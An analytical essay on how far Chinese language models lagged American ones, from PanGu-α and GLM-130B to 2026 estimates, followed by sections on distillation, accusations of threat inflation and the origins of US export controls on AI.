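Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its own Ascend chips, so the model was an important test of Chinese hardware. But Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, called their models "under-trained" because the models were still improving when training stopped. They ran most of their language tests on much smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the full-size model, they reported how well it predicted the next word, which does not show that it could match GPT-3.

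It is also unclear how much training PanGu-α had. Ding and Xiao write that Huawei stopped after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiplying the settings in Huawei's paper gives about 409 billion, which would have taken more computing power than GPT-3 did. Perhaps the team never completed the schedule it published.

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported that Baidu's Titan model beat the best earlier results on 68 sets of language tests. Eight months later, GLM-130B's developers found that their model, with half as many parameters, beat Titan by about 24 per cent on seven Chinese tests.

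GLM-130B is the best evidence of what Chinese laboratories could do in 2022, because its developers tested it in English and let outsiders download it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported in *GLM-130B* that the model beat the original GPT-3 on a wide range of English tests. The margin was only 0.9 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, but the model set a record of 80.2 per cent on a test that involves predicting the last word of a passage.

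A common rule of thumb puts a model's training compute at six calculations per parameter per token. GLM-130B read 400 billion tokens, so the total is

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ calculations

That is about 3,600 in the table's units, almost the same as the figure for GPT-3. Ding and Xiao's figure is about a seventh as large, apparently because they counted 96 GPUs when the developers used 96 servers with eight GPUs each.

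How far China was behind GPT-3 therefore depends on the measure. Chinese developers matched its size in 11 months and its training compute in 17, but GLM-130B's English results came 27 months after GPT-3. By then Google had already announced PaLM, in April 2022. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out to about eight times the training compute of GLM-130B.

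### Why Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion parameters misled people

Wu Dao 2.0 attracted far more attention abroad than GLM-130B. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and *Forbes* presented it as an example of "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China".

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is split into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's later Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, according to Epoch AI. It needs roughly as much computation per token as a dense model a tenth of its size.

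Developers can add experts, and therefore parameters, to a mixture-of-experts model without adding much computation. According to Ding and Xiao's survey, Alibaba trained M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with ten trillion parameters, on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs in ten days. Baidu estimated that ERNIE 3.0 Titan would need 2,048 of the same chips for 28 days. Alibaba's model used about one-eleventh of the chip time estimated for Baidu's, despite having 38 times as many parameters.

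Ding and Xiao explain that the name Wu Dao 2.0 covered a series of models, including one for language and another for generating images. Nobody published a paper describing the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could not tell how much of it was active for each input. Its developers had also worded some of the test questions differently than OpenAI had, so the scores were not necessarily comparable.

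Mixture-of-experts was a sound design. Baidu's researchers wrote in 2021 that they knew of no mixture-of-experts model that had outperformed dense ones, but DeepSeek and Alibaba later used the design for their best models. People were wrong to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense models by total parameters.

### "Not far behind" or years behind?

Ding and Xiao concluded in April 2023 that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones, but they did not estimate the gap in months or years. They based their conclusion partly on the models' size, although they accepted that size had become a poorer guide after the British laboratory DeepMind showed that the amount of training data might matter just as much.

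In July 2021 an English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, the smaller predecessor of ERNIE 3.0 Titan, set a record on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of reading and reasoning tests. But developers usually trained a model on examples of each SuperGLUE task before testing it. A high score showed that they could tune a model for a known test, which is easier than building one that can handle new tasks.

The survey is more useful for showing what hardware the Chinese models relied on. Only three of the 26 development teams said explicitly that they had not used Nvidia GPUs. Some teams were short of computing power even before the United States restricted chip sales. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model on 128 GPUs for 120 days but stopped after 35.

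Two months later, Ding and Xiao gave a much harsher verdict in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Helen Toner (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). They reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought their country's language models were "at least two or three years behind". They compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. The latest disappointment they cited was Ernie Bot, Baidu's reply to ChatGPT. Baidu had shown only recorded demonstrations at the launch, and early users found that the bot struggled with basic arithmetic.

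Events probably explain part of the change of tone. The survey covered models released up to the end of 2022, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than anything in China. The essay also had a different purpose, since Toner and her co-authors were arguing that Congress could regulate AI without giving China the lead. Their estimate of the lag was the opinion of unnamed researchers and was not based on test results.

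### How far behind were they later?

The best-known evidence against the essay is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and R1 competed with OpenAI's o1. Investors feared that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value the following week. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. Recorded Future sells intelligence on security threats. Its analysts relied largely on Elo scores, which rate models, like chess players, by their results against one another.

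Later estimates used a variety of methods. Epoch AI combined many tests into one index. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up the date on which a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The leading Chinese models are mostly of this kind, and the leading American ones are closed.)

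| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese models in general | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| British institute, 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7, down from 6–10 for open models through most of 2025 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

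Raschka's last figure shows why such estimates keep changing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a 64-day-old American model when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. An analyst who measures on release day will find a smaller gap than one who measures just before the next release.

The lag did not shrink steadily either. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about the same that December. Over those months the best American score rose from about 147 to about 154.

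The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro implied that it was about two months behind the Americans. CAISI put the lag at eight months, using a statistical model designed for school exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results, then converted the abilities into points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance.

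GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro scored within three points of each other on three mathematics contests, whose questions are public. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44. On a largely private test of abstract puzzles, the scores were 79 and 46. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers tend to publish results from tests on which their models do well. CAISI is hardly neutral, since the White House has told it to assess adversaries' AI systems. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the British institute's range of four to seven months is closer to CAISI's figure than to DeepSeek's.

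Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). A small gap in scores may not mean the models are close in ability. For example, on a set of hard science questions that CAISI used, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 Pro 90, so the Chinese model made two and a half times as many mistakes.

The same pattern appeared with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The company said K3 approached the performance of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind at release. But the British and American institutes found in tests that K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a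 wide margin*.

Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, pointed out that publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out whether anyone finds a model useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) said that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. The claim about R1 is surely too harsh, but the 2026 models probably deserved more alarm in Washington than R1, which had caused the panic.

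All these figures compare publicly available models. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese laboratories may too.

### Was the "illusion" essay wrong?

The estimate that Chinese models were "two or three years" behind American ones was roughly right about their level at the time. It measured how much earlier American models had reached the same level, and the Chinese model GLM-130B had matched GPT-3 after 27 months.

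The lag appears shorter when measured by how long Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. If they had stayed two or three years behind, they would have matched it in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's largest gap since 2023 is 14 months, which implies that they matched it by about May 2024. When the country behind is speeding up, it will catch up in less time than its past lag suggests. Toner and her co-authors allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but most of their readers would not have expected it within a year.

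They were also too confident that censorship would hold Chinese developers back. Chinese chatbots had to avoid a long list of political subjects, and one chief executive joked to Xiao that the chatbots could not count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Censorship made products worse, but a laboratory can train a powerful model before deciding what the public may ask it. Recorded Future's analysts concluded in 2025 that regulation slowed the launch of public products but was unlikely to hold back frontier research.

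The sceptics were wrong to treat the weaknesses they found as lasting, but none of this proves that they had underestimated Chinese AI in 2022. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist then. R1 used about 13 times as much training compute as GLM-130B, by Epoch AI's estimate, and drew on two more years of published research from around the world.

At least one clue in 2022 suggested that China's lag might not last. Zhipu, which helped build GLM-130B that year, later made GLM-5.2, one of the two models that the British institute found to be only four to seven months behind. People who judged China by Wu Dao and Ernie Bot were looking at its most heavily advertised models rather than its best.

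### Innovation or distillation?

American companies offered distillation as another explanation for how Chinese developers caught up. In distillation, one model (the student) is trained on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The technique is routine, and in 2021 Baidu's researchers used it to distill ERNIE 3.0 Titan into several smaller models that were cheaper to run. The dispute is about Chinese companies using American models as teachers, in violation of the owners' terms of service. Recorded Future reported evidence that some had done so.

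Distillation explains little about the models of 2021 and 2022. Their developers borrowed openly published designs, above all the transformer, but had to solve many engineering problems themselves. The GLM-130B team's training runs kept collapsing, and more than 30 trials failed. The team traced the collapses to the layer that turns words into numbers, where the corrections made during training were sometimes far too large. Cutting those corrections to a tenth prevented most of the collapses. Meta's engineers had dealt with similar collapses by adjusting settings by hand. The GLM-130B team's solution was good, original engineering, though a far smaller advance than inventing the transformer.

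The case of R1 is harder to judge. DeepSeek published its main method, which was to reward the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and other laboratories soon used it. OpenAI hid o1's full working from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But the company could have used ordinary answers from American models at other stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a fifth as much compute to train as GPT-4, a much weaker model. Either better methods or work saved by distilling could explain the difference.

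Test results don't settle the question of distillation either. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting software flaws. A model trained on another model's answers learns best what its developers asked about, so it might do worse on unusual tasks. But a model built with less computing power, or by a developer that had concentrated on the well-known public tests, would have the same weakness.

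Distillation probably shortened the lag but did not account for most of the progress. A company still needs excellent engineers and thousands of chips to train a model that can make use of a teacher model's answers. Many companies elsewhere could have tried the same shortcut, but they have not produced anything as good as K3. Distillation is also a way of following, because the teacher model has to exist first. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, so Chinese developers have yet to show how they would do without someone to follow.

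## Was the Chinese threat inflated?

Some critics thought that advocates of the overtaking case had done worse than make mistakes, and accused them of threat inflation. The term became popular after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and failed to find the weapons its leaders had warned about. Chaim Kaufmann, a political scientist, studied how those leaders had persuaded the public. He accepted that evidence about foreign threats is usually ambiguous and that a careful official may lean towards the more alarming reading. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Kaufmann called this "ordinary conservatism". He gave four signs that someone has gone beyond it, any one of which is enough:

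1. They make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, even allowing for the ambiguity of the evidence.
2. They assume the worst on many factual issues that have little to do with one another. A disinterested analyst would normally find some of them less worrying than others.
3. They apply double standards to evidence, in a way that favours the worst case.
4. They argue in a circle. The Bush administration treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

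Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation more simply, as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The word "attempt" makes motive part of the definition, and outsiders can rarely prove motive. Kaufmann's tests are easier to use because they apply to what people said, whatever they privately believed.

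People can also exaggerate a threat sincerely. Thrall and Cramer describe a common bias in which people attribute a rival's actions to its character and their own to circumstances. Many Americans read China's 2017 AI plan as a sign that China wanted to dominate, and presented their own proposed spending as a response to China. But Chinese officials were partly responding to AlphaGo and the Pentagon's technology strategy.

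Some scholars doubt that anyone can identify threat inflation while it is happening. Leaders cannot see a rival's intentions, so they prepare for the worst, and often only hindsight shows that they overreacted. This is a good reason to judge the warnings of 2017–2021 mainly by what people could have known then.

### Bombers, missiles and Japanese computers

Americans had overestimated rivals before. In the mid-1950s the US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison heavy bombers. Photographs that U-2 spy planes took over Soviet territory in the summer of 1956 proved the claim wrong, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*.

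A similar scare about missiles followed. In late 1957, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1960. By early 1960, the CIA expected it to have 36 by year's end. The Soviet Union had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls its own estimates of the time "reasonable, although erroneous". British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer to the truth, which suggests that the error came partly from analysts' assumptions and not only from Soviet secrecy.

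The alarm over Japan in the 1980s more closely resembled the dispute about Chinese AI. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason from rules and understand ordinary language. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take control of the computer industry. The Pentagon's research agency started its own programme and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade.

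The Japanese engineers built working machines, but these had little commercial effect. The machines used specialised hardware for a style of programming that never caught on, while ordinary computers improved faster. The people who raised the alarm had treated an official plan as a forecast and assumed that the planners had chosen the right technology, whereas the Air Force had miscounted.

Some readers of China's 2017 plan also treated it as a forecast. But the precedent is not conclusive evidence about China, because the state's plan did not commit Chinese companies to one kind of machine. They were free to change direction and soon did.

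### Who made the charge about AI?

In November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed Kai-Fu Lee's book for *Foreign Affairs*. Their review, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, made one of the earliest detailed cases that Americans were exaggerating China's AI strength. They found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016, and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They thought Lee's book would encourage arms-race thinking, although Lee himself had warned against it.

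As evidence, they reported that insiders at Tencent said the company struggled to combine data from its own departments. The $150 billion semiconductor fund that other analysts had cited as a sign of China's strength had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

Zwetsloot and colleagues thought Lee was so keen to correct people who underestimated China that he overestimated it. They called this "understandable" and did not accuse him of dishonesty. But they worried about consequences such as governments rushing accident-prone weapons into service because they believed they were losing a race.

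The NSCAI drew sharper criticism because of its membership. Besides Schmidt, it included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology, rejected the premise that the commission was independent and free of conflicts of interest.

Critics also objected that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) met in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, asked the commission for its records and access to its meetings. Two weeks later EPIC sued, complaining that the commission "has operated almost entirely in secret". That December a federal judge ruled that the commission had to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

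The government then argued that a body covered by that law could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and held that the commission had to obey both laws. EPIC (2021) credits the rulings with forcing the commission to hold public meetings. The two sides settled in July 2021, four months after the commission's final report.

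The lawsuit is relevant to threat inflation because democracies rely on open argument to weed out exaggerated claims, although the court did not consider whether the commissioners were right about China. For more than a year, outsiders who might have challenged the commissioners' evidence could neither see it nor attend their meetings. They had a better chance to challenge it in the months before the final report.

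The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, focused more on how people used the idea of a race than on whether it was accurate. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argued that companies and security officials invoked China to resist competition and privacy laws and to win public money for AI. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, had earlier called the Chinese threat "a really convenient narrative" for the industry, in remarks the institute republished as *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*.

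Other critics argued that the threat from the Chinese military as a whole was inflated. Swaine (2022), in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, complained that American assessments often relied on poor evidence and "grossly hyperbolic language", which made China seem "10 feet tall". He wrote for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy. The Watson Institute's *Reality Check* examined one senator's claim that Chinese military spending was roughly equal to American spending. It estimated the Chinese total for 2022 at $292 billion to $476 billion, and found that the United States still spent far more. These studies make it more plausible that people also exaggerated China's strength in AI, but they contain little direct evidence about it.

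### Who gained from the alarm?

Javers (2022), in *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*, reported for CNBC that Schmidt and organisations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times while he chaired the NSCAI. In the same period, the commissioners recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI and drafted legislation, some of which Congress passed word for word. People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed his investments in a confidential government filing. Javers found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules. Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal ethics office, said the investments were legal but "absolutely a conflict of interest".

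Schmidt also had money in China. In 2019 his family's foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that invests through Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese firm with large AI holdings, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024). In 2021 the commissioners called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and used it as an example of the competition the West faced. Schmidt's finances do not neatly explain his warnings, because more federal spending could have helped his American companies but a tougher policy towards China could have hurt this investment.

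Large technology companies used China as an argument against regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper presenting new competition bills as a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

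A chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers a general explanation for such lobbying. A few organisations gain a lot from an ambitious foreign policy, while its costs are spread thinly over the whole population. Those organisations therefore have good reason to fund studies and advertisements about foreign threats, while hardly anyone has much reason to fund a reply.

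But having an interest in a claim does not make it false. If Zuckerberg would have said that breaking up Facebook would help China whether or not it was true, then his saying so is not evidence either way, and the claim should be judged on other evidence. That evidence did not support him, since Beijing was itself taking action against Alibaba and Tencent for abusing their market power.

Schmidt's investments gave readers little reason to doubt Allison and Schmidt's figures on payment apps, which outsiders could check against other sources. The investments are a better reason for caution about his broad judgement that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor", which readers had to take partly on trust.

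Some people also had an interest in playing the threat down. Companies that sold chips or software to China wanted to keep selling there. Dean Garfield, who ran a trade group for large American technology companies, told *Politico* that fears of a Chinese lead were "grounded in hysteria". CSET produced much of the sceptics' evidence on chips and spending. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A funder that fears a reckless race might welcome findings that China is behind. But rejecting CSET's estimates for that reason would be as wrong as rejecting the NSCAI's because of Schmidt's investments.

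### The $70 billion forecast

General Jamieson forecast that China would spend at least $70 billion on AI by 2020. In Washington this circulated as a forecast of *government* spending, and in that form it was threat inflation. The figure was more than China reported spending on all public civilian research in 2018, so no disinterested expert who checked would have found it plausible. Commentators also applied a double standard by comparing a figure for the whole country with the Pentagon's AI budget alone.

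The case against Jamieson herself is weaker, because she may have meant private as well as public spending, in which case her figure was high but not absurd. Still, she published no method, and she invited her audience to compare the figure with American spending. Most of the inflation came from people who repeated the number without asking what it covered. Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation requires an attempt to create concern, so some of these people may have been careless rather than guilty of threat inflation in that sense.

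### Chaillan's "done deal"

Nicolas Chaillan's statement that China's victory was "already a done deal" is the clearest example of threat inflation among the three. He was predicting the outcome of a contest that would run for another 15 to 20 years and depend on future inventions and budgets. Even if secret intelligence had shown that China was stronger in 2021 than outsiders knew, it could not have shown that the outcome was settled. Chaillan said within days that the United States had not lost.

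He also used a double standard. He judged the United States by the Pentagon's worst habits, which he had seen himself, but China by its size, its investment and its government's power over companies. He did not show that the Chinese military bought software any better, and Elsa Kania had found that it had its own problems with staff and data.

His complaints about the Pentagon could still be true. He may have exaggerated because years of milder warnings had achieved nothing, which would make his motive easier to sympathise with but would not make his prediction any sounder.

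### The NSCAI's warning

The commissioners' main forecast, that China could take the lead within a decade if trends did not change, passes most of Kaufmann's tests. Experts such as Kania, who had no stake in the commission's budget proposals, thought something similar was possible, and the Allen Institute's projections for highly cited papers were consistent with the forecast. The commissioners also did not assume the worst on every issue, since they rated the United States ahead on half of their scorecard.

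Elsewhere they were less careful, writing that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within ten years, a sentence quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. "Likely" is much stronger than "could", and their own scorecard gave it limited support. Robert Work thought China needed five to ten years to catch up in algorithms alone, and a Chinese lead in hardware depended on something as drastic as the capture of Taiwan.

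They also applied a mild double standard when they scored "integration". Work put China ahead because it had a coherent strategy, which meant judging China by its plan on paper and the United States by its performance.

The commission's warning as a whole was closer to what Kaufmann called ordinary conservatism than to threat inflation, although the commissioners leaned towards the alarming end of the range. Journalists and critics often made the warning sound more alarming than it was. Salon (2021) quoted a *Washington Post* headline that said China "could trounce" the United States, and pointed out that the term "AI arms race" did not appear in the commission's report. Responsible Statecraft nevertheless wrote that the commissioners had declared one.

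### The case for guarding against underestimation

The people accused of inflating the threat had serious replies, including that critics were using China's current capabilities to rebut a forecast. This is a good defence of the NSCAI but not a complete one, because the missile gap was also a forecast, and those who warned of it never claimed that the Soviet Union already had hundreds of missiles. The commissioners had better reasons to expect China to keep gaining in research and talent than in chips.

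Their forecast is also hard to test because they made it conditional. They can say the warning worked if the United States changes its policies and stays ahead, or that nobody listened closely enough if China takes the lead by 2031. Either explanation might be true, but critics can fairly ask what result would have counted against the forecast.

Defenders of the warnings also argued that Chinese secrecy justifies caution. Michael Kuiken, a member of Congress's China commission, told an audience in May 2025 that the Chinese were "doing better than we think they are" and that he assumed "their best is behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He had some grounds, since DeepSeek had just surprised most Americans. But secrecy can also hide weakness, as the Soviet Union's secrecy about its missiles hid how few it had.

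The most important reply to the charge of threat inflation is that underestimating a rival can be disastrous. Americans had also made that mistake before. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

A little arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *U* the cost of ignoring a real threat and *O* the cost of reacting to one that does not exist. Reacting is the better bet when the expected cost of doing nothing is higher:

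p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (U + O)

If ignoring a real threat would be nine times as harmful as overreacting to a false one, a threat is worth acting on when its probability is above 10 per cent. A government can therefore have good reason to prepare for a Chinese lead that it thinks unlikely. That does not justify officials in calling a 10 per cent chance likely. They can give their actual estimate and explain why it is high enough to worry about.

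The calculation also depends on *O*, which Swaine thought people usually set too low. He argued that exaggerating the Chinese threat could be at least as dangerous as underestimating it, because each country would arm against the other and make war more likely. If he is right, *O* is at least as large as *U*, and the probability must be at least 50 per cent for a drastic response to make sense.

Both sides have a point, because the harm from overreacting depends on the policy. If the Chinese threat to the American lead turned out to be small, the United States would still benefit from having funded basic research and admitted more foreign scientists. Rushing untested weapons into service would do far more harm if the threat had been exaggerated, so it requires much stronger evidence.

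Some sceptics, including Toner, Xiao and Ding in their 2023 "illusion" essay, underestimated how quickly China would improve. Reversing Kaufmann's tests to look for a pattern of best-case assumptions could also catch this kind of mistake, but critics of threat inflation have seldom applied the tests to their own assessments.

### Did the Chinese exaggerate too?

Some of the most alarming claims about Chinese AI came from China. Provincial officials announced enormous investment funds to impress Beijing, and developers advertised Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion parameters without publishing a paper on the model. Kai-Fu Lee needed investors and customers to believe in Chinese technology. Americans who repeated such claims to argue that China would overtake the United States were often passing on promotional material rather than inventing a threat.

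The Soviet Union had done something similar during the missile gap, when it had few missiles and gained from seeming to have many. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Soviets added to American uncertainty at every opportunity.

China's leaders had less to gain from boasting, because their country still depended on American chips and software and could lose access to them. When American officials attacked "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan, Chinese state media largely stopped mentioning it. Chinese scientists and military officers also had reason to stress their country's weaknesses, since a gap with the United States helped them argue for bigger budgets. American analysts therefore had to consider who was speaking and to whom, rather than discount every Chinese statement equally. For example, a city's announcement of a fund deserved more suspicion than an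 engineer's complaint about domestic chips.

### The charge returns

The dispute revived when many Americans began to describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. Two months later Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, an American company that already had a $249 million Pentagon contract, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

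Transformer, an AI news outlet, traced warnings about China through a decade of lobbying. It cited a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

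But the critics' argument had changed. In 2018 Zwetsloot and colleagues said that China was weaker than people claimed. That was harder to maintain once Chinese models were only months behind, so Transformer put more weight on China's aims. It pointed out that the government's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing had not gathered the country's computing power for a single effort. The five-year plan published in March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" towards general AI.

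This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence that China will not build such systems, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2025) also challenged the idea of a race, arguing that neither country could achieve lasting dominance in the technology. If that is right, even a real Chinese lead would be less alarming than most people on either side of the debate had assumed.

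## How did these assessments shape export controls and security policy?

In August 2018 Congress told the executive branch to identify emerging technologies essential to national security and to control their export. Officials first considered controlling almost every branch of AI, from neural networks to voice cloning. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines needed to make them, but left most AI software uncontrolled. Officials acted largely out of fear that China would overtake the United States, and they learned what a control could achieve from the sceptics' finding that China could not make advanced chips.

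### A list that covered most of AI

Both parties supported the Export Control Reform Act. Akin Gump (2018), a law firm that advises exporters, told clients that Congress was mainly worried that Chinese investors were buying into young American technology companies in ways existing law did not cover, and that China was using American technology that was not subject to export controls to modernise its economy and armed forces.

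Section 1758 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, makes officials weigh three things when they identify a technology for control:

1. how far other countries are developing it;
2. what a control might do to its development in the United States;
3. whether a control would actually limit its spread abroad.

Officials must also take public comments and propose the same control to the international groups where allied governments coordinate their export rules.

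The Commerce Department began in November 2018 by requesting comments through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The request listed 14 categories of technology, including robotics, quantum computing and AI. The AI category gave 11 examples, including deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and "AI chipsets". Taken literally, the list covered most of what AI companies did, although Commerce said it would not extend its powers to fundamental research, which was already exempt.

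The categories largely matched those in a 2018 report on China from the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, according to Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018). That report had warned that Chinese investors were getting early access to important American technologies. An alarmed assessment of China thus shaped a government list fairly directly, though the list by itself imposed no controls.

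### The case for a small yard

Samm Sacks told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019 that the government should choose a few vital technologies and protect them aggressively. She called this "small yard, high fence", a phrase she borrowed from the former defence secretary Robert Gates. She said nobody could know in advance which technologies would turn out to be crucial, so she offered criteria instead of a list. A technology should face tighter control if:

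1. it is essential to military technology, and not merely something the armed forces use or could use;
2. only a small group of experts in the United States or like-minded countries understand it well;
3. the United States is truly ahead, and the technology comes only from the United States or from countries that enforce similar controls.

Most AI software failed these tests. The same face-recognition program could help aim a drone strike or identify customers in a shop. Companies published much of their best work online, where a foreign army could obtain it. Sacks also warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products without American parts if those parts became hard to buy, and pointed out that American chipmakers paid for research with profits from China.

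Helen Toner, who testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission the following month, had similar objections to broad restrictions on AI research. She instead wanted immigration reform and American leadership in setting technical standards, as summarized in CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*. Ezell and Foote (2019) argued in *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* that an overly long list of controlled technologies would reduce output, exports and jobs in American technology industries.

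The case against controlling software is stronger if China is good at AI, because a country that can write its own software loses little when the United States stops selling it. People who believed China was on course to overtake the United States therefore had a reason to want export controls, but controls on software were unlikely to achieve much.

### One narrow rule

In January 2020 Commerce did control one kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send it to any country except Canada. The rule applied only to software that did all of the following:

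- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in geospatial images;
- evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation between the examples;
- trained a neural network on them;
- used the trained network to find more such objects.

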